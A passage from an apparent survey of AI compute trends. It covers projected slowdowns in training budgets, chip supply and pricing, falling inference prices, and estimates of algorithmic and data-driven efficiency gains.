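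Some replies to his post argued that he had overstated the slowdown. One reader objected that Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin once demand stopped growing, and that data centres would become 30–60% cheaper. Nesov calculated that even a 62% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If the saving came before 2029, it would sharpen the contrast with later decades.

Another reader estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If each year factories produced 30% more AI chips and each square millimetre of chip became 20% faster, computing would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached nearly the same rate by assuming budgets grow 10% a year, and agreed that the second 2,000-fold rise might arrive by 2045. In both versions, computing grows about a third as fast as before.

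A third objection, by contrast, is that sales of AI chips pay for much of the research into better ones. If sales stopped growing, research spending might too, and price-performance would then no longer rise 40% a year. Nesov replied that research takes many years to reach products, so the 2030s could still benefit from money spent in the 2020s. But by the earlier estimate of returns to chip research, the rate of progress would still halve after about 15 years of constant effort.

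Nesov assumed that a large technology company could afford to spend about $80 billion a year. Amazon now spends almost three times that, though on data centres for many customers and not on one training system. But with costs rising 2.35-fold a year, even a tenfold larger budget would delay the slowdown by only 2.7 years.

His later estimates, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, follow the same pattern. He writes that models with 2 trillion weights were possible in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. He expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold step takes twice as long as the one before.

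Factory capacity could become a limit at about the same time as budgets. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips used around 15% of fab capacity. At that share, AI chip production could double fewer than three times by taking capacity from phones and other products. After that, it could grow only as fast as companies built new fabs or got more chips from each wafer.

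### What large demand does to chip prices

High spending on chips spreads the cost of developing a new node over more wafers, as it does the costs of masks and design. If a foundry spends $10 billion on development, that adds $5,000 to the cost of each wafer if it sells two million, and $1,000 if it sells ten million. A node that would lose money in a small market can therefore be profitable in a large one. Specialised chips also need large sales to repay their design costs, and Google is now building up inventory to sell TPU systems to others.

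In the short run, extra spending mostly raises prices, because a new fab takes years to build. If spending grows 78% while prices rise 20%, buyers get 48% more hardware. Higher prices account for part of the growth in capital spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027 partly because memory and storage cost more.

These two effects work on different timescales, so a boom can make chips more expensive for several years and cheaper later. The later price drop depends on manufacturers believing that demand will last. Long purchase commitments such as Alphabet's help persuade them to build.

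### The falling price of AI output

Customers usually want an answer or a working program, and the number of operations needed to produce it matters to them only because it affects the price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly that price fell for a fixed level of performance between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token available at the time. Counting tokens matters because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason.

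They then fitted the equation

*log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time*

Here β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score. In the main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7 a year on AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out no change.

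To separate the causes, they first looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Providers of these models compete and can't charge much more than their computing costs, so price cuts should mostly reflect technical progress. The gap between open models and the whole sample gives a rough measure of competition. Finally, they divided by the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year, a factor of 1.43.

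| Test | Total price fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

The estimates for algorithms agree closely, but each is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval on GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. "Algorithms" also covers everything left over, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The result also depends on which models are included. Across all open models, including those that were never the best value, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware costs did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the poorer-value models had other goals, such as speed.

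The hardware factor may be slightly too high. It comes from an Epoch AI study whose title gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. That would make the hardware factor 1.3 and leave a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms.

These price falls apply to a fixed level of performance. The cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant.

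Better algorithms make tasks cheaper without lowering the price of hardware. In the opening section's example, 10¹⁸ operations cost 40 cents, so a task that takes 5 × 10¹⁸ operations costs $2. If a new algorithm needs a third as many operations, the task costs 67 cents at the same price per operation. A customer who was willing to pay $2 for the task could therefore pay up to three times the old price per operation. When chips are scarce, better algorithms can push rents up, in which case chip owners keep part of the gain.

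### How fast training improves

The efficiency of training a model is harder to measure than the price of running it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year. Their central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold, and their error ranges span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) settles on 4-fold a year, or a doubling every six months.

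Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and tests quickly become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over many years. Models can also do well on a test without being equally good at real work. Using Epoch AI's range instead of the threefold rate in the first table would change hardware's share of the growth in effective compute from 19% to between 8% and 24%.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much less to algorithms. In their data, computing at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold (about twelve doublings), while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold (about three doublings). Because their methods differed, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability. An estimate that omits these private advantages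 will understate what the best laboratories have achieved.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that changes to the models themselves had begun to matter more. Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. In small training runs, six years of better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better methods.

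Used together, the newest data and methods improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 44-fold, so the gains partly overlap. Patel and Han warn that better filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text without losing much capacity. Most of their gains also came from choosing better parts of the same web pages, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

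### Whether slower hardware would slow algorithms too

Multiplying three growth rates assumes that an algorithm saves the same share of the work at any scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate but notes that the savings could grow with the amount of computing. If they do, some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from buying more chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for such an effect. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all the changes tested, including the change of network design, together increased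 it by a factor of only 7.9.

They then compared two network designs at different scales. The LSTM, an older design, processes text one token at a time, while the Transformer, on which most current language models are based, handles many tokens in parallel. For a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. For a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

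| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Product | About 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. For a small training run, a decade of algorithmic progress might have produced only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years.

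With computing budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows 63% a year, even without new inventions. These rates imply that the lead rises with roughly the 0.35 power of the budget. If budgets grew only 49% a year, the lead would grow 15% a year, and if they grew 22%, it would grow 7%.

This changes the first table. At recent rates, physical computing grows about 2.65-fold a year, so the scale effect would account for a factor of 1.4 in the threefold algorithmic gain. The remaining factor of 2.1 would come from improvements that work at any scale. If spending stopped growing and hardware improved half as fast, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold.

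The breakdown extrapolates a very long way, from models with at most 29 million weights to 2023 training runs that used about 100,000 times as much computing as the LSTM experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning could have narrowed the gap between the designs. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computing, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

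Researchers may also have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if it stopped growing, they might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then understate what algorithms could achieve on fixed hardware.

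Finding new algorithms takes computing as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small trials but fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate whether companies can replace computing with more research labour. The first suggests that they can do so easily. The second allows for experiments that grow along with the largest AI models, and it suggests that extra researchers achieve little without extra computing. The data on research budgets and wages are too limited to choose between the two.

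More efficient algorithms partly relieve this shortage, as Forethought points out, because they also reduce the computing that experiments need. If an experiment needs a third as many operations, the same chips can run three times as many experiments. Developers also need time to learn how to use the computing they already have. Redwood Research therefore guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after growth in computing did. If budgets reached their limit in 2029, the effect might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.
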